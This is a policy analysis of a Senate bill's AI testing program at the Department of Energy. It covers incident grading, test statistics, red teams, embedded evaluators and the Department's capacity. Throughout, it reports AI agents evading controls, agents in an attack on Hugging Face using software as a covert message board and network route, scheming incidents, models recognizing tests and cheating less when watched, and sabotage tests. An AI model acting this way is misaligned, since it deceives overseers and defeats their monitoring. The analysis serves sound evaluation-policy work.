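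A definition based on harm would miss most of these warnings. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents that have actually caused serious harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). California also counts some events that only increase risk, such as a model evading its developer's controls through deception. New York initially tied its definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's approach. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules go further than the EU's by requiring investigations of near misses.

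The argument against a broad definition is that people stop listening to warnings. Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition of loss of control, officials may end up "crying wolf" over events that fall short of it. Most recorded misbehavior is minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. Nobody has verified the reports, but even if they were all true, citing only the total would give the wrong impression of how serious they are.

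*Scheming in the wild* (2026) found 698 incidents related to scheming over five months, after scoring reports out of 9 and discarding those below 5. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9. Either the total or the number with the top score, taken alone, could mislead readers about how common scheming was.

Counting incidents without regard to severity can also hide a worsening trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined autonomous vehicle incidents, 96 percent of which were negligible or minor. The number of incidents had leveled off, but giving more weight to serious ones showed signs of an upward trend. The evidence is weak because only three incidents were rated "substantial" and the trend did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

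Grading incidents by severity would keep the early warnings without letting them swamp everything else. Suppose two systems each attempt 1,000 test tasks:

| Grade | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction, with no lasting effect | 75 | 3 |
| Did damage outside its task | 5 | 2 |
| Defeated security or monitoring | 0 | 3 |
| Resisted people who were trying to stop it | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **80** | **8** |

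Although System A's total is ten times worse, the grades indicate that System B is the one to worry about and that System A mostly needs better training in following instructions.

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how much harm it does and how difficult it is to stop. Their lowest grade, "deviation", covers everything below about $1.4 billion in economic damage. The scale is useful for national emergency planning, but the deleted file and the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly get the same grade.

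METR's scales would suit the program better. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, grades 44 cases separately for how far the agent overstepped its task and how hard it tried to conceal this. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top tier is for agents that resist an active investigation or a shutdown. Testers could use such scales before anyone had been hurt, because they measure what oversight an agent got past instead of what the damage cost.

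Grading incidents takes judgment, and developers would lobby for lower grades. The program would also need a rule for grouping related events, or it might record the Hugging Face attack as 700 incidents, one for each agent that joined. *Designing escalation criteria* cites European financial rules that combine incidents with the same root cause. S. 2938 neither requires nor forbids grading or grouping incidents, so the Secretary could adopt a scale without an amendment.

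Recording more incidents would not have been enough to prevent the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Its staff traced this to agents that were using supporting software as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but decided they did not need to stop the test. A scale based on harm would have supported that decision, because little damage had occurred by then. The staff would have had good reason to stop the test if the scale had instead been based on the barriers the agents had already got past.

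## How the tests would work and what they could show

Section 5(b) of the U.S. Senate bill would require the program to do three kinds of testing: standardized and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause adverse AI incidents; attacks by red teams; and, where feasible, independent assessments and blind evaluations. The bill doesn't describe any particular test, so the Secretary of Energy would have to decide what the testers do.

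Imagine a developer that is about to release a coding agent and expects customers to give it 10 million tasks a day.

### The standard tests

The program would first need a working copy of the agent, or remote access to one, with the same tools that customers would get. Testers would then give it a fixed set of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task, the agent might have to speed up a slow database without changing any customer records, even though deleting old records would be the quickest way to do it. Software would log every command the agent ran, and a person or another AI model would check the log for incidents. The result would be a count of incidents, perhaps zero in 3,000 runs.

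Giving every system the same tasks would let the department compare companies, which is difficult when each company picks its own tests. But fixed tasks lose their value if they leak and developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Classifying the tasks and replacing them regularly both help prevent this, although replacing them makes results harder to compare from year to year.

This kind of test is best suited to loss of control and scheming, which depend mostly on the agent's own behavior. It is only partly suited to weaponization. Testers can measure how much the agent helps someone write malicious software, but the likelihood of an incident also depends on whether a hostile group tries, which is a question for intelligence analysts. Some other incidents in the bill's definition don't suit the test at all. Testers couldn't learn whether the agent will erode healthy labor markets,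 for example, however many times they ran it.

### What zero incidents in 3,000 runs means

An agent that passes 3,000 runs without an incident may still cause incidents. If it causes one in 0.1 percent of tasks, each run has a 99.9 percent chance of going well, and the chance that 3,000 independent runs all go well is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. At any higher rate, that chance would be even smaller. The testers could therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than about 0.1 percent. For any large test without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately this upper limit.

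*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents by multiplying the probability of failure by the number of uses. At 10 million tasks a day, a 0.1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 incidents a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but a test of 3,000 runs with no failures cannot rule out 10,000. Lowering that upper limit to one incident a day would take 30 million runs without a failure. At an assumed $5 a run, that would cost $150 million for one model, compared with $15,000 for the original test.

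Whether 10,000 incidents a day would be tolerable depends on how serious they are. The same paper gives failure rates under three definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful answers and the broadest including gibberish. The program could similarly report a separate limit for each level of severity.

The bill also doesn't specify whether "likelihood" means the chance of an incident in one task, in a day or over the system's lifetime. The chance per task is the most useful, because anyone can combine it with an estimate of how much customers will use the agent.

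The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If testers repeat 30 tasks 100 times each, they have 3,000 runs but have seen the agent in only 30 situations. Even if it never failed, it could still be prone to failure in about 10 percent of the situations customers would create (3 divided by 30).

Running every task only once is also a mistake, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Counting only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them and Qwen to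 63.9 percent. These models are much weaker than the ones the bill would cover, so the percentages may not apply to those. But the experiment shows that a test with one answer per request can miss both harmful behavior and a difference between two models.

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Customers will give the agent jobs that the testers did not anticipate, on systems with faults that nobody planted. Finding no failures in 3,000 test tasks sets no statistical limit on how often the agent would fail in those cases.

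Testers can at least estimate the chance that another run on similar inputs would reveal a new kind of failure. If 3,000 runs produced 12 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, a standard estimate of that chance is 12 divided by 3,000, or 0.4 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that testers can recalculate after every run, so they could keep testing until the limit was low enough. Someone would still have to decide when two failures differ enough to count as separate kinds, and the calculation is a poor guide to inputs unlike those in the test.

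### Forecasting rare failures

Since 30 million runs would be impractical for most tests, researchers have looked for ways to forecast rare failures from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, developed at Anthropic and two research institutions. It relies on the fact that two prompts can both produce safe answers in a test even though one is much more likely to produce a harmful answer.

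For each prompt, testers estimate the probability that the model will respond with the behavior they are worried about, which they can do by running the prompt many times. They then use the most dangerous prompts in the sample to calculate how quickly the highest probability rises as the sample grows. If the pattern continues, they can estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set than the one they tested.

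In a made-up example, testers find that the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.034 percent chance of making the coding agent sabotage a file, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.25 percent chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about -8 and -6. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, here three-quarters. The predicted logarithms for 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million prompts are therefore -4.5, about -3.4 and about -2.5.

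| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's chance of causing sabotage | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.034% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 8.0% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted a line through the ten highest values in the sample. They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 72 percent were that accurate. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

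An error of a factor of ten could still decide whether the agent is released, since a forecast of 1 percent might mean 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to produce a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because this took much less work than collecting and judging thousands of full answers. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method was right 75 percent of the time when predicting whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

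The researchers also tried forecasting misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They generated 100,000 sets of background instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. This is closer to what the program's evaluators would want to know about scheming, but picking an answer from a list is very different from working on a company's computers for six hours. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that the responses might not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended situations.

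The coding agent's 10 million tasks in one day are about 3,300 times the 3,000 in the test. Jones and colleagues say their experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, so even one day of use is somewhat beyond the range they studied. They expect the method to work at larger scales too, but checking that would require the enormous tests it is meant to avoid.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mix. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that when behavior on common inputs reveals little about behavior on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict behavior on the rare ones. It proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, with little or no loss of safety or performance. Developers would have to do this training themselves, because the program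 would receive the model only after training had begun.

Angell and colleagues' method needs fewer answers to measure the probabilities themselves. It alters a model's internal calculations so that the model gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If the normal model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in 10, each such answer from the altered model counts as one-thousandth of an answer. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model would be harmful, and 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the normal model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

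In the researchers' tests, the method matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which gives the department a good reason to ask for the weights or for permission to alter a copy on the developer's computers. The researchers also found that merely rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk across all the ways customers might word the same request.

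### When a model recognizes a test

These calculations hold only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. Testers can't take that for granted if the agent can tell it is being tested. More runs would not solve this problem, because 3,000 or even 30 million would show only how the agent behaves in tests.

There is now good evidence that models can often recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model whether a record looked like a test, using several versions of the question. In random pairs of one test record and one real record, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The weakest model did so 76 percent of the time, and guessing would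 have scored 50 percent. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognize a test when asked, which is different from thinking about it unprompted and acting on it. They also cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was being evaluated in up to a third of some scheming tests. Counting such written reasoning probably underestimates how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize one without writing about it.

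The UK AI Security Institute's work suggests that testers can make a test environment realistic but have more trouble making the opportunity to misbehave look real. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute tested whether several models would sabotage AI safety research. The models could barely tell its staff's real coding sessions from ordinary tasks run in its test environment. But when asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could both distinguish the sabotage tests from real use. The results were initial evidence that Opus 4.5 Preview does not tend to sabotage safety research, but the institute warned that it might miss a model that sabotages research only when very confident of not being caught.

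The evidence on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is weaker. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported an experiment with a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the figure fell to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. If Fable 5.2 sometimes suspected a test even without the added statement, it might cheat more than 34 percent of the time in a situation it believed was real.

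This was a couple of days' work, which the post calls "very tentative". It used one obvious honeypot, which the author chose because the added sentence had been especially revealing before. The same author also found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the honeypots but did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. A program that relied on honeypots might therefore report a large improvement that customers would not see.

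Other researchers have altered models' internal calculations to change what the models seem to believe. According to a summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo Research's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it. This is more direct evidence than a model's own comments, because the experimenters controlled the awareness. But altering a model's internals may change more than its awareness, so some of the effect could have another cause.

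However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognizing a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. A model's mention of a test is therefore not enough reason to discard a result. Li and colleagues also point out that a model that recognizes a simulation might behave worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

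Developers could help by publishing better measurements. Anthropic judged that recognition of a test had influenced a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticizes the company for giving little or no indication of whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct the results.

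If the coding agent recognizes 80 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 600 of the 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it treats customers. The upper limit on its incident rate rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent (3 divided by 600), or 50,000 incidents a day. The testers would not know which 600 runs to count. If the agent recognized every test, a clean result would give them no statistical limit on the incident rate.

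Testers can partly address the problem of models recognizing tests. They can build tasks from records of real work, with the customers' permission, and drop the tasks that models most easily identify as tests. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score alongside each safety result, which would at least warn readers. Testers with access to a model's weights can also try to suppress its recognition internally. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then made it behave in a test as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but Hua and colleagues knew what they had trained their model to do, and the program's testers would not know this about the models they test.

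Sometimes the testers won't be able to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. The program should be free to do the same. But the bill calls for data on likelihood, which could push testers to produce a number even if they don't believe it.

### Attacks by red teams

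Unlike the people running the standard tests, a red team tries to make the coding agent misbehave. It starts with a goal, such as getting the agent to write software that could shut down a water plant, and looks for any way to reach it. The team would need the version customers would get, to test whether the safeguards hold, and a version without safeguards, to see how much damage the agent could do if they failed.

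The bill requires the tests to "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques that the program anticipates in the real world, and the red teams to have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". The obvious comparison would be a hostile intelligence service. Testers can't see such a service's methods, so they would have to infer them from intelligence reports and from attacks on other systems. Because the bill refers to "anticipated" techniques, they would also have to predict attacks that don't exist yet.

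The team would report which attacks worked, how much skill and time they took, and what the agent did next. One successful attack after 40 hours would prove that the safeguards can be bypassed, but it wouldn't measure how likely an incident is, because attackers choose their requests deliberately and will repeat whatever works. The program should therefore keep red-team results separate from the incident rates in the standard tests, since averaging one successful attack into 3,000 ordinary tasks would make a serious weakness look like a rate of 0.03 percent.

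If the red team spends 500 hours without success, the earlier shortcut gives an upper limit of 3 successes per 500 hours. If attackers around the world then spend 100,000 hours on the agent, and are no more skilled than the red team, as many as 600 successes would be consistent with the red team's result. This estimate is rough, and the real danger is greater than it suggests, because attackers learn from their failures and share what they find.

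Testers can use AI models to produce many more attacks than people could write. Jones and colleagues showed how forecasting might help testers choose between many attempts by a cheap model and fewer by a better, more expensive one. Their forecasts picked the better option 63 percent of the time, a small gain over the 54 percent they would have scored by always choosing the option that was more often right. But the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time when the options differed by more than a hundredfold, which is when a wrong choice wastes the most.

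Red-team results also go out of date quickly. A developer may fix the flaw the team found, and the fix may create another. People will invent new jailbreaks after the agent's release, and the agent will change with each update. The bill doesn't require the program to retest a system, so the Secretary would have to decide how often to retest.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that deliberately causing many severe failures may be unsafe even during evaluation, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test for which OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse requests. The government's red team would do much the same with some of the world's most capable models. Running the tests on a network with no outside connection would reduce the risk considerably, but the bill sets no safety rules for the program's tests.

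### Outside assessors

The government's testers could make mistakes or face pressure to reach a convenient result. The duty to arrange independent assessments "to the extent feasible" seems meant to guard against both. The bill doesn't specify whether the assessors must be independent of the developer, the department or both, and it sets no qualifications for them. By contrast, a House bill that six lawmakers proposed in July 2026 would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

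An outside team could repeat some of the department's tests on the coding agent, but it would probably learn more by examining how the developer made and used the agent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company practices, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the idea, but OpenAI's account of the months before the attack supports the argument.

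Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) shows what such a team could look for. It sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests and red teams found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to while employees were using it, and that monitors would have detected the reasoning behind an attempt. Only the second claim resembles what the bill describes. The others depend on training records, logs and monitoring systems, which the department could request but the standard tests would not examine.

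OpenAI agreed to a limited trial of this approach in November 2026. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months. OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own monitors may have missed.

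The trial is good evidence that independent assessment is feasible for at least one large developer, which would make it harder for a Secretary to claim otherwise. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed on the terms with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but criticized them for falling short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Under the bill, the Secretary could request the records from the developer and share them with assessors the department chose. Those assessors would be more independent of the company but less independent of the department.

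The bill does not require evaluators to work inside AI companies. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require embedded evaluation during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 at the same hearing. Embedded evaluation would work well with the bill's testing program, because embedded evaluators could show the department's testers where to look.

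### Blind evaluations

The bill also calls for "blind model evaluations" but doesn't specify what should be hidden from whom. The most familiar method is to hide a system's identity from its graders. A grader who admires the coding agent's developer, or hopes to work there, might excuse a questionable command that would count against a rival. Removing the company's name from the logs makes this less likely.

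The agent's writing style could still reveal which model it is, and AI graders may respond to style even when they don't know whose model they are grading. Li and colleagues gave six models records of one another's real use and had them judge whether each record came from a test. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's records as the most like real use. Which model produced a record explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. The judges showed little favoritism toward their own company's models, so these differences were mostly due to style. The judges were looking for tests rather than grading safety, so the effect on safety grades could be smaller or larger, but the program should check for it.

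The program could also withhold the questions from the developer, which matters most for a standard test that the department plans to reuse. The department could also test without notice, using the version that customers use, to make sure the developer had not supplied an unusually well-behaved one.

These measures would not stop the agent from recognizing a test. Hiding the company's name from graders and keeping tasks secret from the developer don't make an artificial task look more realistic to the agent. To keep the agent from knowing it is being tested, testers would need convincing tasks or control over its internal calculations, with the limits described above. Blinding also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If all 3,000 tasks involve databases, the results won't show how the agent handles a power grid, even with honest graders and secret questions.

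### Secrecy and replication

The bill requires the standard tests to be classified and also calls the third-party assessments "classified." There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Both the questions and the correct answers in a test about nuclear weapons can be secret. A published list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers until developers fixed the flaws, which might never happen for downloadable models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, partly to keep developers from seeing their test questions.

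But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Li and colleagues could improve on an earlier measure of models' ability to recognize tests because its designers had published their method. They found that its fixed set of questions understated this ability in some models, and they published their own software and data so that others could check their work. The post about Fable 5.2 originally had a more alarming title, which its author withdrew after another researcher commented. In a classified program, only people with clearances and a reason to see the material could make such corrections, and very few people might have both.

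The bill says that the outside assessments should "maintain transparency and reliability". Cleared assessors could make the results more reliable, but a classified assessment probably wouldn't provide much transparency to anyone outside the government. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles a similar problem better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. S. 2938 would give outside assessors no comparable right.

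The program could publish a good deal without revealing dangerous details. For the coding agent, it could release the number of runs, the kinds of task, the definition of an incident, the results with their margins of error, and an estimate of how often the agent recognized that it was being tested. Other researchers could then check the statistics and try similar tests on less dangerous tasks. Agencies can normally classify information only if its release could harm national security, so it would be hard to justify classifying a test of whether an agent obeys a refund limit. Congress could require the program to keep its methods and results unclassified wherever possible.

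For the material that has to stay secret, a second cleared team could repeat the most important tests with its own tasks and graders, ideally before any results go to Congress. If the first team found no incidents in 3,000 runs and the second found 30, the department would know that at least one of the tests was missing something.

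## Whether the Department of Energy could run the program

To run the testing described in S. 2938, the Department of Energy would need people with security clearances, classified computers that can run very large models, and experts in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber weapons. It would also need people who know how AI agents misbehave and can tell a deceptive agent from one that is making mistakes. The department has ample nuclear expertise and secure computers, but much less publicly documented experience with misbehaving agents.

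### Staff and computers

The department has AI testbeds at seven facilities and more than 40,000 scientists and engineers, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). In September 2025 the department operated the world's three fastest supercomputers. The weapons laboratories employ thousands of people who already hold security clearances.

The department is less ready than these totals suggest. Most of its scientists work on subjects such as physics, materials and energy, and few have tested a chatbot by trying to trick it. The strategy prioritizes hiring and keeping machine learning engineers, and it lists uneven use of AI across the department and old infrastructure as problems. AI companies pay these engineers far more than a laboratory can. A new employee's clearance may also take longer than the 90 days the bill allows for setting up the program.

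Computing should be a smaller problem than staff. Suppose testers run a coding agent 3,000 times, using a model with a trillion active parameters and a million tokens per run. At two operations per parameter per token, the whole test takes 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the bill's threshold for training. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, but 100 H100 chips running at a tenth of their top speed would still finish in about four days.

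The department could therefore manage with a modest classified cluster instead of its supercomputers, which already have other work. The bill reserves no time on them, and some would be awkward to use. El Capitan, the Livermore machine that runs nuclear weapons simulations, has AMD chips, whereas Google runs its models mainly on chips of its own design. To run a Google model on El Capitan, engineers would have to adapt the software and then check that the model still behaved the same way. OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer are evidence that a laboratory and a willing company can solve such problems.

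Other security agencies may be worse off. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the shortage of advanced chips was especially severe at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not set aside enough money for facilities to house the chips. Those agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud.

### What the department already tests

The department's best qualification is its work on nuclear weapons. According to its AI strategy, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has developed a red team that studies how a model could help a terrorist group or a country build a nuclear weapon or improve an early design. The agency also uses its own AI models to assess the nuclear risks of companies' proprietary models. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency to build a filter that identifies dangerous conversations about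 nuclear technology.

Testing AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge is hard to do without the department. One model may give a fluent, detailed description of a weapon that would never work, while another supplies the one fact a bomb maker was missing. Only someone who knows the right answer can tell which is more dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret by law. Whichever agency ran a federal testing program, it would need experts from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for these tests.

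The laboratories also have experts on biological and chemical threats. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether AI models could help people do biology lab work. This is relevant experience, though a study of one company's models is much smaller than a program that tests every large developer's systems.

For cyber risks and critical infrastructure, the department has two new testbeds at Lawrence Livermore. The first, Mjölnir, is for AI models that help run or plan the power grid. A utility or technology company uploads its model, and the testbed attacks it. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results estimate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or intrusion. For example, testers might slightly alter the weather data that a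 model uses to forecast electricity demand, then measure how much the forecast changes. They can run the same attacks on a rival model to measure which holds up better and by how much.

Mjölnir mostly treats the model as the target of an attack. This suits the part of the bill about threats to infrastructure, because a utility that relies on a model that is easy to manipulate could black out a city. It is less suited to the parts about loss of control and scheming, where the danger comes from the model itself and there may be no attacker.

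The second testbed, Stormbreaker, is closer to what the bill requires. It tests language models and agents in simulated power systems and other settings where software controls physical equipment. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more parts of the setup, such as the agent's instructions, tools or surroundings, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

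In a limit discovery test of an agent that has to restore power to a district after a storm, testers would add broken lines and faulty sensors until the agent failed. This would mainly measure the agent's skill, which is useful for judging how much a utility could rely on it in an emergency and how much it might help a hostile group attack a grid.

### Little experience with loss of control

The announcements of Mjölnir and Stormbreaker do not mention deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. The department may have done classified work on these subjects, but its published work gives little reason to think it has much practice testing for them.

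Stormbreaker could still be a good place to start. Testers could give the agent a job it could not finish honestly in time, and access to a safety lock it was ordered to leave alone. They could then use configuration transfer to run the scenario with and without a visible monitor. An agent that opened the lock only when it thought nobody was watching would be much more alarming than one that failed to restore the power.

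Building such a scenario is probably easier than working out from the logs whether the agent misunderstood the order, ignored it, or behaved well because it recognized the test. Expertise in power grids or plutonium helps little with this analysis. Most of the people who do it regularly work at the AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute, or small groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

Moving the program to the Commerce Department would not fill this gap by itself. Commerce's CAISI says it focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so it too would have to build a team for loss of control. Either agency could bring in outside groups, as the bill encourages, but those groups are small and their staff would need clearances. Apollo's trial at OpenAI takes six people, so doing the same at five companies would take 30, not counting the people needed to run tests at government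 laboratories.

### Ninety days and no new money

The Foundation for American Innovation objected that the department would have to "build out" the program within 90 days. It was criticizing Senator Blackburn's draft, but S. 2938 sets the same deadline. The bill requires the department only to "establish" the program, which is easier than building it out. A Secretary could do that by creating an office, appointing a director and announcing that the program was open, without testing anything.

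President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework, may indicate how the department's program would go. A White House official said the agencies had finished on time but would not say when companies would start using the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Agencies can write a document by a short deadline, but hiring staff, getting them security clearances, fitting out secure rooms and agreeing on terms with developers take longer.

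The later deadline is harder to meet. The Secretary would have to give Congress a plan based on test results within 360 days of enactment, which leaves 270 days after the program opens. If clearances and contracts took six months of that, the department would have about three months to test systems and draw conclusions. It could save time by starting with a few developers and borrowing staff who already had clearances, but the first results would probably include little evidence about loss of control.

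The bill also provides no money. Coyle pointed this out soon after the bill's introduction, and the Foundation for American Innovation called the version in Blackburn's draft "another unfunded mandate". Congress usually authorizes spending on a program in one law, often up to a stated amount, and provides the money in a later one. The Senate text does not authorize a specific amount, although it invites the Secretary to suggest "additional funding" for the permanent system that might follow. Fines would not fund the program either, because they would normally go to the Treasury.

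Until Congress funded the program, the Secretary would have to pay for it from existing budgets. The department spends heavily on AI. It recently announced $293 million in competitive funding for 26 scientific and technical challenges, including the cybersecurity of AI tools, as part of the Genesis Mission, the administration's initiative on AI for science. But agencies can generally spend funds only on the purposes Congress approved, so the Secretary could not automatically use that money for testing. Some members of Congress would also defend any program that lost money to the testing program.

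The best available comparison is a House discussion draft from June 2026, led by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The money would pay for voluntary guidelines and standards as well as evaluations.

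A rough estimate for the Department of Energy's program is lower, at least at first. It assumes that the program tests 30 systems in its first year, about the number Epoch AI projected would be above the training threshold by the start of 2027, and that each test takes ten people three months. The program would then need 75 full-time testers, who would cost about $23 million at an assumed $300,000 each for pay and overhead. Renting 1,000 advanced chips all year at $2 an hour each would add about $18 million, for a total of roughly $40 million.

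That leaves out secure buildings, outside assessors and repeat tests, any of which could be expensive. The work would also grow. Epoch's projection of more than 200 models by the start of 2030 implies nearly 60 new ones a year, which would take about 140 testers on the same assumptions. A budget of $100 million a year therefore seems reasonable for a serious program. That is a small sum for the federal government, but far more than the department could cover by cutting minor expenses such as travel.

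### Voluntary testing at Commerce

The department would start well behind CAISI, which works with at least five major developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and those agreements continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, along with other research. According to NIST, they also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI leads the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of such experts that was created in 2024 and has included the Department of Energy from the start. CAISI can therefore already draw on some of the department's knowledge in its tests.

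There is decent evidence that this cooperation has made models safer. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of specific security improvements they made because of tests by CAISI and its British counterpart. Both companies made these improvements without being threatened with a fine. But companies have their own interest in fixing security flaws that hackers could use, and they may be less cooperative about a finding that would delay a profitable release.

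CAISI's position weakened in June 2026. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's new order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA) and publish its research where possible.

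### The June 2026 executive order

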